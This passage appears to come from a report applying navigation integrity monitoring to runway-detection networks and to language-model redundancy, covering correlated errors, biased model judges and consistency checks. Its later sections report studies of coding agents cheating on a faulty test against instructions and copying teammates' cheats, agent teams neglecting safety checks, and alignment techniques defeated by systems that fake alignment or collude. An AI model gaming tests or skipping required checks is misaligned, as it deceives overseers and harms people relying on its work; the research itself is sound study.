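The residual test raises an alarm, but it doesn't bound the error when there is no alarm. In August 2026, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues supplied that bound by calculating protection levels for all six unknowns. They treat the relationship between the aircraft's position and the pixel coordinates as linear for small changes, which gives the same equation as for satellites. A fault is a corner marked in the wrong place, with the error in any direction. For each corner, the program finds the direction of error that moves the calculated position the most relative to the residual it produces. The rest of the calculation follows the satellite formula.

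The team tested this in a simulation that used no photographs or neural network. The runway was 3 kilometres long and 50 metres wide, and the program added random noise with a standard deviation of one pixel to each coordinate. The permitted integrity risk was one in 100,000, which is 50 times what aviation allows for an LPV-200 approach. The table gives the protection level for the aircraft's distance along the approach, which was the least certain of the three position coordinates.

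| Distance to the runway | Points marked | Unknowns | Along-track protection level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 | Position and orientation | Over 700 m |
| 2 km | 4 | Position only | Under 140 m |
| 1 km | 4 | Position and orientation | Over 400 m |
| 1 km | 20 | Position and orientation | About 32 m |
| 1 km | 30 | Position and orientation | Under 26 m |

A protection level of 400 metres means that, with only two spare measurements, the test can't rule out an error of that size at the permitted risk. It doesn't imply that such errors are common. The bounds for sideways position and height were much smaller, at 24 to 52 metres, but these would still be too large for a Category I precision approach, which has a vertical alert limit of 10 to 15 metres.

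The "position only" row assumes that another instrument, such as a gyroscope-based inertial sensor, supplies the aircraft's orientation. This leaves three unknowns instead of six, and so five spare measurements instead of two. At 2 kilometres, the bounds fall to about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres in height. The calculation treats the supplied orientation as exact, so any error in the other instrument would increase these bounds.

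Marking more points along the runway's edges also lowers the protection level, and Beyer Bruvik and colleagues worked out how quickly. With n points, the noise part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as the noise in an average usually does. The fault part shrinks faster, in proportion to n to the power −3/4, because it is the product of the slope and the detection boundary. The slope falls in proportion to 1/n, since each point has less influence on the answer and can be checked against more points. The detection boundary rises in proportion to the fourth root of n, since noise from the extra points makes a single fault harder to notice.

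For large n, the noise part dominates, so the whole protection level should follow 1/√n. The simulation fits this well between 20 and 30 points, where the rule predicts a fall from 32 metres to 26. Between 4 and 20 points, the rule predicts a fall from 400 metres to only about 180. The simulated level fell much further because four points are close to the minimum needed for any test.

If the network is overconfident, the test will give more false alarms and the protection level will be too small. Suppose that its errors follow a bell curve but are 20 per cent larger than it states. With two spare measurements, a threshold meant to give one false alarm in 100,000 would give about one in 3,000. The extra alarms are a nuisance, but they err on the side of caution. The protection level is less safe because it is proportional to the stated uncertainty. In the simulation, noise alone should exceed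 its part of the bound about once in 200,000 times, but it would do so about once in 7,000 with the larger errors. A calibration error that looks minor on a graph can therefore use up the whole risk allowance.

### One faulty corner, and an assumed fault rate

With four corners, the protection level can cover a fault in only one. If one corner is wrong, the other three still supply six correct measurements, just enough to determine the six unknowns. If two are wrong, only four correct measurements remain, and some pairs of errors will exactly match a real change in the aircraft's position or orientation. Such a pair would leave no residual, so the protection level would be infinite. With n points and six unknowns, the method can monitor at most n − 3 simultaneous faults, so covering any two faults requires at least five points.

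The test caught the 184-metre error, which affected both far corners, and it can catch many other two-corner faults. But a protection level has to hold for every fault on its list, so the list can't include two-corner faults if the test can't detect some of them.

Whether the test can safely leave out simultaneous faults depends on how common they are. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues had no record of past faults, so they assumed that each point has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, independently of the others. The chance that exactly one of the four corners is faulty is then about 4 in 10,000. Half of the permitted risk is allotted to faults, so the test is allowed to miss about one fault in 80. The chance of two faults at once is about 6 in 100 million, which is small enough to ignore.

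The weaker part of this assumption is that corner faults are independent. A network that mistakes another feature for the far end of the runway will misplace both far corners. If that happened once in 10,000 images, two-corner faults would be more than a thousand times as common as the calculation assumes. Their probability would be ten times the entire permitted risk, and with four corners the protection level would not cover them.

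The rate of 1 in 10,000 may also be too low. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a newer network on a larger dataset, LARDv2, and tested it on 47,472 images. The median error was 1.9 pixels but the mean was 4.4, which the team attributes to a minority of images with very large errors, often because something hid part of the runway. If only one corner in 10,000 were wrong, even an error across the full diagonal of the crop would add just 0.03 pixels to the mean, so large errors must have been much more common in this test. Some of them might not count as faults if the network had also output a large uncertainty, but this network did not output uncertainties.

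Beyer Bruvik and colleagues say that engineers would have to establish the fault rate and check the calibration before anyone used these protection levels in operation. The researchers plan to do both with LARD images. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the fault rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent corner predictions without a fault. Images of the same runway are not independent, so the number of different runways and conditions matters more than the number of images.

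### Errors that all the corners share

The runway test has the same blind spot as the satellite test. Valentin and colleagues (2025) point out that it becomes less effective as the errors in different corners become more correlated, and that it cannot detect pixel errors that are all perfectly correlated.

Suppose a camera mount has bent slightly, so that every corner appears 20 pixels too far to the left. Turning the aircraft's nose a little to the right would produce almost the same image, so the calculation gives the wrong heading and still fits the corners nearly perfectly. An independent measurement of heading would help. With the heading fixed, the program could fit the shift only by moving its estimate of the aircraft's position sideways, which affects near corners much more than far ones. For the simulated camera at 1 kilometre, moving 10 metres sideways shifts the near corners by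 about 74 pixels and the far corners by about 18, so an equal shift of all four would leave a residual.

A network could also mark the wrong runway. About 64 per cent of the images in LARDv2 come from airports with parallel runways, and two or three runways can appear in one image. If a network marked all four corners of a neighbouring runway with the same dimensions, the corners would fit a possible aircraft position exactly. The residual would be small, but the calculated position would be wrong by the distance between the two runways. To show the network which runway to find, the 2026 team painted a small coloured square in the corner of each image from an airport with parallel runways: red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre. The residual test still cannot confirm that the network has marked the intended runway.

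Correlated errors also weaken the case for marking more points. One network finds all 20 points in the same image, so haze, blur or a misjudged edge can shift many of them in the same direction. The simulation drew the noise for each point independently, and the fall from 400 metres to 32 depends on that assumption. The method can allow for correlated noise, but engineers would first have to measure how strong the correlation is on real images.

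None of these calculations accounts for an attacker, who could alter a scene so that a network misreads it. For example, a car's network can mistake black lines painted on a road for lane markings. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in their survey of runtime monitors, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that such alterations are likely to fool general-purpose monitors and need specific defences.

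### European guidance and the network's internal features

Aviation authorities want evidence about how a network works as well as test results. The standard for aviation software, DO-178C, treats testing as only one part of verification, because tests cannot show that a program has no errors. This limitation is a particular problem for neural networks, because engineers don't specify a network's behaviour line by line and so can't trace each part of it back to a requirement. A network might also do well on test images by relying on an accidental feature of those images.

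The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The paper covers "learning assurance", which is evidence that training has produced a reliable system, and how far people can understand what the system does. EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. Its first formal proposal is dated 10 November 2025, according to *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), a notice from the Czech civil aviation authority. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal is to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency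 was still working towards those specific requirements in September 2026.

The concept paper identifies three things to monitor while a system is running: its input, its output, and its internal representation of the situation. The residual test and the protection level monitor the output. The 2026 study by Valentin and colleagues addresses the internal representation by checking whether the network has picked up the features of a runway at all.

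Their network is a vision transformer, which divides the crop into 256 square patches and calculates a list of 384 numbers for each one. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, so the team used dictionary learning to find 512 patterns from which the list for any patch can be approximated by adding up eight of them. They then tried to separate the patterns that reflect the runway from those that reflect the style of the picture. LARDv2 contains runway images from a flight simulator and three mapping services, which differ in colour and texture. A pattern that appears equally often in all four sources probably reflects the runway or its surroundings, while one that appears mostly in a single source probably reflects that source's style.

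The team labelled the more evenly distributed half of the patterns as content and the rest as style. The patches that most strongly activated a selection of the content patterns showed runway markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines. By the team's measure, the network's final layer relied on content patterns for 82 per cent of its output. A second network, which had not been pre-trained on other images, reached 80 per cent even though its average error was 7.4 pixels instead of 4.4. A high share of content patterns may be necessary for a trustworthy network, but it did not distinguish the better network from the worse one.

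The monitor is a simple formula. Its score starts at a level that marks the image as unusable and rises when certain patterns are active. It uses only 34 of the 512 patterns, and 78 per cent of those are content patterns. The team tested it on crops that contained the runway and on crops from the same images that left out all four corners. It achieved an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.96, which means that for a randomly chosen pair with one crop of each kind, the monitor scores the crop with the runway higher 96 per cent of the time. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

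The result shows that the monitor can detect whether the runway is in the picture. The experiment did not test whether it can detect wrongly marked corners, although Dario and colleagues argue that monitors of this type should always be tested on whether they catch the network's wrong answers. In the 184-metre failure, the runway was clearly visible and the network marked its end in the wrong place, so the patterns for runway markings and edges could well have been active. The AUROC also averages over all possible thresholds, so it does not give the number of false alarms or missed cases that a pilot would experience.

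### Comparing three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues ran the kind of test they recommend, on a related task. Their network draws a box around the runway, which would supply the crop for a corner-marking network. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from its training data. They counted a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 per cent of the area the two boxes covered together. By this standard, the network made a mistake on 20.2 per cent of the images.

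The team compared three monitors. An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are normal for a landing approach. An image monitor measures brightness, colour saturation, the amount of detail and the number of edges, and rejects images with values that were very rare in training. An internal monitor records the ranges of values that the network's last internal layer produces for correct detections in training, and rejects any detection with values outside those ranges. The percentages in the table are calculated from the rates the team reports.

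| Monitor | Mistakes caught | Images rejected | Mistakes among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Image | 20% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Internal | 20% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| All three together | 48% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

The three monitors mostly caught different mistakes, so together they caught almost half. But they rejected 40.8 per cent of all the images, including correct detections that made up 31 per cent of the total. Rejecting the same share of images at random would catch about 40.8 per cent of the mistakes, so the combined monitors did only slightly better than chance. The error rate fell from 20.2 per cent across all the images to 17.7 per cent among those the monitors accepted. The internal monitor was the most selective, catching nearly twice as many mistakes as random rejection would. The team concludes that the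 loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

The results changed when the team added blur, fog, noise or excess brightness to the images. With medium or heavy random noise, the image monitor caught every mistake, but only because it rejected every image. The internal monitor did poorly on these images, catching only about 6 per cent of the mistakes under the heaviest noise. Dario and colleagues suggest this is because it depends on the network's own calculations, which the noise also disrupts. A monitor that shares its inputs with the system it checks can fail at the same time for the same reason.

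The operating-conditions monitor also depends on satellite navigation. The team assumed that it would get the aircraft's position from a sensor such as GPS. If the camera system is there to replace GPS when GPS fails, the monitor would lose its position data just when the crew needed the monitor.

Unlike the residual test, the three monitors do not compare the detected runway with its known dimensions. The residual test can catch a misplaced corner even in a normal image, but it needs a network that marks exact points and a runway whose size is on record. The three monitors need less information about the runway, but they give no bound on the error.

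### Why the method carried over

Before Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, Gupta and Gao (2021) had used a neural network to compute protection levels for cars, in *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization*. Their network compared a camera image with a three-dimensional laser map of the streets to estimate how far the car's supposed position was from its real one. They repeated this for 24 positions near the supposed one, combined the results into a single probability distribution, and took the protection level from its tails.

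On a drive the researchers had not used for training, the true error exceeded the protection level about 1 per cent of the time, which matched the permitted risk of 1 in 100. When they relied only on the network's uncertainty estimate for a single position, the error exceeded the bound about 5 per cent of the time in the forward and sideways directions. False alarms were frequent. When they set a stricter risk limit, either the failure rate did not fall to match it, or the bounds and the number of false alarms grew considerably. The risk that aviation permits for an LPV-200 approach is 50,000 times smaller than 1 in 100.

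To get their bound, Gupta and Gao had to learn the whole distribution of errors from examples, and examples of very rare errors are scarce. The runway method gets its bound from geometry, which determines how far each fault on the list can move the position before the test detects it. The method still needs a reliable fault rate and good calibration, but it doesn't need examples of every large error.

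The satellite method therefore works here mainly because the runway's dimensions are known. Surveyors have measured its length and width, so the program can check the network's output against figures that did not come from the network. Without those measurements, the program could not detect that a runway was 184 metres too short.

The network's outputs are also numbers, and their errors have a size and a direction. Engineers can divide these errors by a standard deviation, add up the squares and calculate the effect on the aircraft's position. The formulas don't depend on the network's internal design, so they apply to any network that marks points and outputs an uncertainty estimate.

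An aircraft, like a ship, has a true position against which researchers can measure the error in an estimate. The program that generates a synthetic image records exactly where the camera is and where each runway corner should appear, so researchers can measure how far a misplaced corner shifts the estimated position.

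## Asking several language models the same question

Most answers from a language model can't be checked against an outside reference like the runway's surveyed dimensions. Developers therefore often ask several models the same question, or have one model judge another's answer, and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. The extra models serve the same purpose as a receiver's spare measurements, and the check depends on the models making different mistakes.

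### Programs written separately

Engineers first tested this assumption on programs written by people. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. A related design on the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control the wing flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, all three fail together on only one input in a billion.

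Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had been through several million tests.

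Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. They did so 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one version. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Programmers who have no contact can still produce this pattern because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs each fail on 1 per cent of inputs, but only within the same difficult 2 per cent, where each has an even chance of failing. They will fail together on 0.5 per cent of inputs, which is 50 times the 0.01 per cent expected if their failures were independent.

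Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers answered that these critics had misdescribed it. The researchers had concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests, not that it was useless. At most eight of the 27 versions failed on any one input, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right every time.

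Independence is also hard to prove by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming it at the reliability life-critical software needs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that three versions fail together less than once in a billion inputs, engineers would need about three billion tests without a joint failure. The question has become more practical now that language models can easily write extra versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people starting to try this.

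### How often models give the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so overall agreement reveals little about whether their errors are independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. The researchers used published answers from two leaderboards of multiple-choice tests.

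| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance figure is higher for Helm because its questions have three wrong options each, while most of Hugging Face's have nine. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs, and the researchers rated a quarter of the 1,800 combinations by hand. The models' differences from the human ratings were also strongly correlated.

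Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but on Helm, accuracy made a bigger difference. The team's regression predicts 60 per cent agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to about 74 per cent. Sharing a company adds only 2 points. A developer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore find that their errors are less independent than expected.

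It isn't clear why accuracy has this effect. Kim and colleagues cite other research in which different networks developed similar internal representations, which could lead them to similar mistakes. Errors in the tests may also contribute. If the answer key is wrong, good models that give the right answer are all marked wrong on the same question.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, which the answer key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key itself was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions were rare, however, and Bradley found strong correlations across thousands of ordinary errors.

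### Judges that favour similar models

Correlated errors also affect grading when one model judges another. The judge marks a wrong answer as right if it shares the other model's misconception, and marks a correct answer as wrong if only the judge is mistaken. On the Helm data, Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones.

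To measure this bias, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed a measure of similarity that did not rise merely because two models were both accurate. Their measure, called CAPA, is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to every option. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models might each be right 80 per cent of the time on questions with four options. If their answers were independent, both would be right 64 per cent of the time and both would choose the same wrong option 1.3 per cent of the time, so the expected agreement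 is 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent of questions, their similarity is (80 − 65.3) ÷ (100 − 65.3), or 0.42. Independent models would score 0, and identical, fully confident models would score 1.

The team then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. The judges had no answer key, but the researchers had each model's results on multiple-choice versions of the questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B was right only 41 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 per cent.

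All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even outside their own model family. The correlation between similarity and marks remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Choosing a judge from a different company therefore doesn't remove the bias if the judge makes similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other, even though CAPA adjusts for accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The evidence is limited because it comes from multiple-choice tests and the researchers did not alter a model's similarity to see whether a judge's marks would change.

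### Nine judges worth about two votes

The cost of correlated errors can be expressed as a number of votes. If k judges have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair has correlation φ, the variance of their average error is

(σ² ÷ k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average of n independent judges would have a variance of σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the panel:

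effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.4 are worth 9 ÷ 4.2, or about 2.1, independent votes. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1 ÷ φ, where φ is the average correlation, so a panel with a correlation of 0.4 can't be worth more than 2.5 independent votes, however many judges it has.

| Correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
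|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Halving the correlation from 0.4 to 0.2 makes three judges as informative as nine.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models classified pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

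Kohli tried several remedies, but none helped much. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. Keeping only the best judge from each family left 1.93 effective votes. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap, apart from an unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority on another.

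Some of the correlation may come from ambiguous items, which people also disagreed on. But on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of the people gave the same answer, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. By a rougher estimate, ten human labels on the same datasets were worth four to six votes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reported a lower average correlation, 0.206, among ten open-weight judges (models that anyone can download), whose ten votes were worth 3.51 independent votes. The paper also gives an example in which accounting for correlation changes the conclusion. When a statistical test treated 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers as independent, the result was 2.03 standard errors from zero, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. Treating each pair as one observation reduced the result to 1.52.

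The number of effective votes measures how much averaging reduces the usual scatter, but not the probability of a rare error that all the judges share, which matters more for integrity.

### When every model is wrong

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) showed that the probability of all models being wrong together has to be measured directly. For example, suppose two pools of three models each answer four questions. In the first pool, no model is wrong on the first question, and a different pair is wrong on each of the others. In the second, all three are wrong on the first question, and a different single model is wrong on each of the others. In both pools, every model is wrong on half the questions and every pair is wrong together on a quarter, so the pairwise correlations are identical. Yet the first pool gives at least one correct answer to every question, while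 the second gives none to one question in four.

Chen measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all the models failed on the same 17, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3 per cent. The count is small, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent, but Chen also found more joint failures than predicted on harder mathematics and on programming problems. Advanced RAIM similarly assigns a separate probability to constellation-wide faults.

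How often all the models failed together depended heavily on the question format. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. When Chen asked 79 questions of the same kind in free-response form, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. Multiple choice hides joint failure partly because some models can guess the right answer. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is about three in ten million.

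When every model is wrong, no method that picks one of their answers can be right, but comparing the answers can still reveal an error if the models are wrong in different ways. Satellite receivers make the same distinction between detecting a fault and excluding it. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but they gave the same wrong label on only 29 of them. Those 29 were 9.1 per cent of the panel's unanimous answers. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02 per cent of unanimous answers would have been wrong.

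### What a second model still catches

A second model's opinion is less useful when the models' errors are correlated, but it still helps. In Kohli's test, the panel's majority was right on 90.9 per cent of unanimous items and 63.1 per cent of those where the models disagreed. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, although about one in eleven unanimous answers was also wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much a second check can catch. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

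p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4 per cent of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8 per cent, so the second checker catches about half of the first one's mistakes. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this figure only to 8.2 per cent, whereas halving both error rates while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2 per cent.

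The team tested this on 15 open-weight models from five families. They read each model's judgement of a claim both from its yes-or-no answer and with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise true claims from the model's internal values. One type of probe gave an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, shared errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

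On average, a second probe exposed 39 to 43 per cent of the more accurate one's mistakes, depending on the type. The models' own answers exposed far fewer. On three of the datasets, the median pair exposed only 1 to 16 per cent, partly because the models answered yes too often. A different model can therefore catch a substantial share of errors, but how researchers read its judgement matters at least as much as which model they use.

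Diversity also helps if the models are about equally good. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model. The mixed group was right 2.7 percentage points more often on average. When Chen combined models regardless of quality, a majority vote did worse on average than the best member, because weaker models outvoted it.

None of these experiments included a model with a hidden objective, so the results cover only ordinary mistakes. Two models from different companies might be less likely to share a hidden objective than a common misconception. If so, comparing them would detect manipulation better than these figures suggest. But when a request has many good answers, such as a request for a dessert recipe, two models will normally differ, so disagreement is weak evidence of manipulation.

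### Agents that copy each other

In the cases so far, the models answered separately. But developers increasingly run language models as agents, which use tools and carry out tasks, and let them read each other's work. This can make their errors much more correlated.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the only way to pass it was a cheat that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Across 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid varied what each agent could see of its teammates' work.

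When agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. If three agents cheated independently at the 7 per cent rate, all three would cheat in about 3 of every 10,000 cases. If they worked in turn and each saw the previous cheats accepted, all three would cheat in about 600 of every 10,000.

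Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could still see a method that passed the faulty test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. The rate was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest.

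Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially before a cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. When the record listed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

The effect did not appear in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, but in the networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks with one faulty test, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often such cheating starts or spreads in ordinary use.

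### Agents that leave the checking to others

Working in a team can also make agents less likely to check at all. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers that all used the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which to favour.

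With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the others. How a model performed alone therefore did not predict how a team of its copies would behave.

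The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each group member leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing cases, and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. Another language model labelled the behaviours from the agents' records. It had access to each run's result, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. The same behaviours explained the gap less well on the news task.

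Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Group chats helped only in some cases. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, and one programmer became responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any part of it. This brought the sepsis results back to about the level of a single agent. A similar arrangement also worked best when Claude Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals. The study covered only Claude models, so it is unclear how well the remedy works for others.

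### Alignment techniques that fail together

Developers also use redundancy when they combine several techniques for making AI systems safe. If ten techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail under the same conditions, the combined failure rate is still 10 per cent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use this comparison to argue that shared weaknesses should influence which techniques researchers develop. Even a rare common cause can account for most of the risk. If one condition defeats all ten techniques once in 1,000 times, the total risk is at least ten million times higher than it would be if the failures were independent.

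Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a system that learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals. They based their classifications on theoretical argument and published results, and describe them as exploratory. They give no probabilities, so the comparison can identify possible common causes of failure but cannot measure the resulting risk.

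Three techniques that fit easily into current training have nearly the same weaknesses: reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same method with feedback from an AI model, and supervision of a stronger model by a weaker one. All three could fail if a system pretended to be aligned, or if judging its work were as difficult as doing it. Using them together may therefore add less protection than their number suggests.

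Other combinations overlap less in how they can fail. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which could fail if the systems colluded. Representation engineering changes the internal values that a network associates with concepts such as honesty. It does not depend on two systems opposing each other, but it might fail against a system that had learned to deceive early in training. Dung and Mai think debate could expose such a system. They therefore recommend research on combining the two methods.

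Both techniques could still fail if a system behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations. Dung and Mai judge that six of the seven techniques have this weakness. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. However, they expect it to be less capable than conventionally trained systems, which would give developers a reason not to use it.

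## Testing whether a model's answers fit together

People can sometimes find a language model's mistakes without knowing the right answers or consulting a second model, by asking it related questions and checking whether its answers contradict each other. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an election as an example. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40 per cent chance of winning by at least 1 per cent of the vote, and a 50 per cent chance of winning by at least 5 per cent. At least one of these forecasts must be wrong, because every win by at least 5 per cent is also a win by at least 1 per cent.

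### What an inconsistency proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out the general form of such a check. If some relation P holds between the questions, then a relation Q must hold between the correct answers:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

Here the x's are the questions and the y's are the correct answers, which the tester doesn't need to know. If P holds for the questions but Q fails for the model's answers, those answers cannot all be correct. In the election example, P is the fact that the larger win implies the smaller one, and Q is the rule that the larger win cannot be more probable than the smaller one.

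The check does not identify which answer is wrong. Changing both forecasts to 45 per cent would remove the contradiction. This would improve both forecasts if the true probabilities were 50 and 40 per cent, but it would make a correct forecast wrong if they were 40 and 30 per cent.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. A model that gave the candidate a 70 per cent chance of the smaller win and a 60 per cent chance of the larger one would pass, even if the candidate had already withdrawn. Checks based on the laws of probability can't detect false forecasts that obey those laws, just as the receiver's residual test missed an error shared by all three instruments. Fluri and colleagues warn against fully trusting a model that passes simple checks.

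An inconsistency proves an error only if the questions are related in the way the check requires. For instance, two wordings of a question may differ slightly in meaning. Yuan and colleagues used a language model to write and screen their related questions, then reviewed 150 groups by hand and found no mistakes.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

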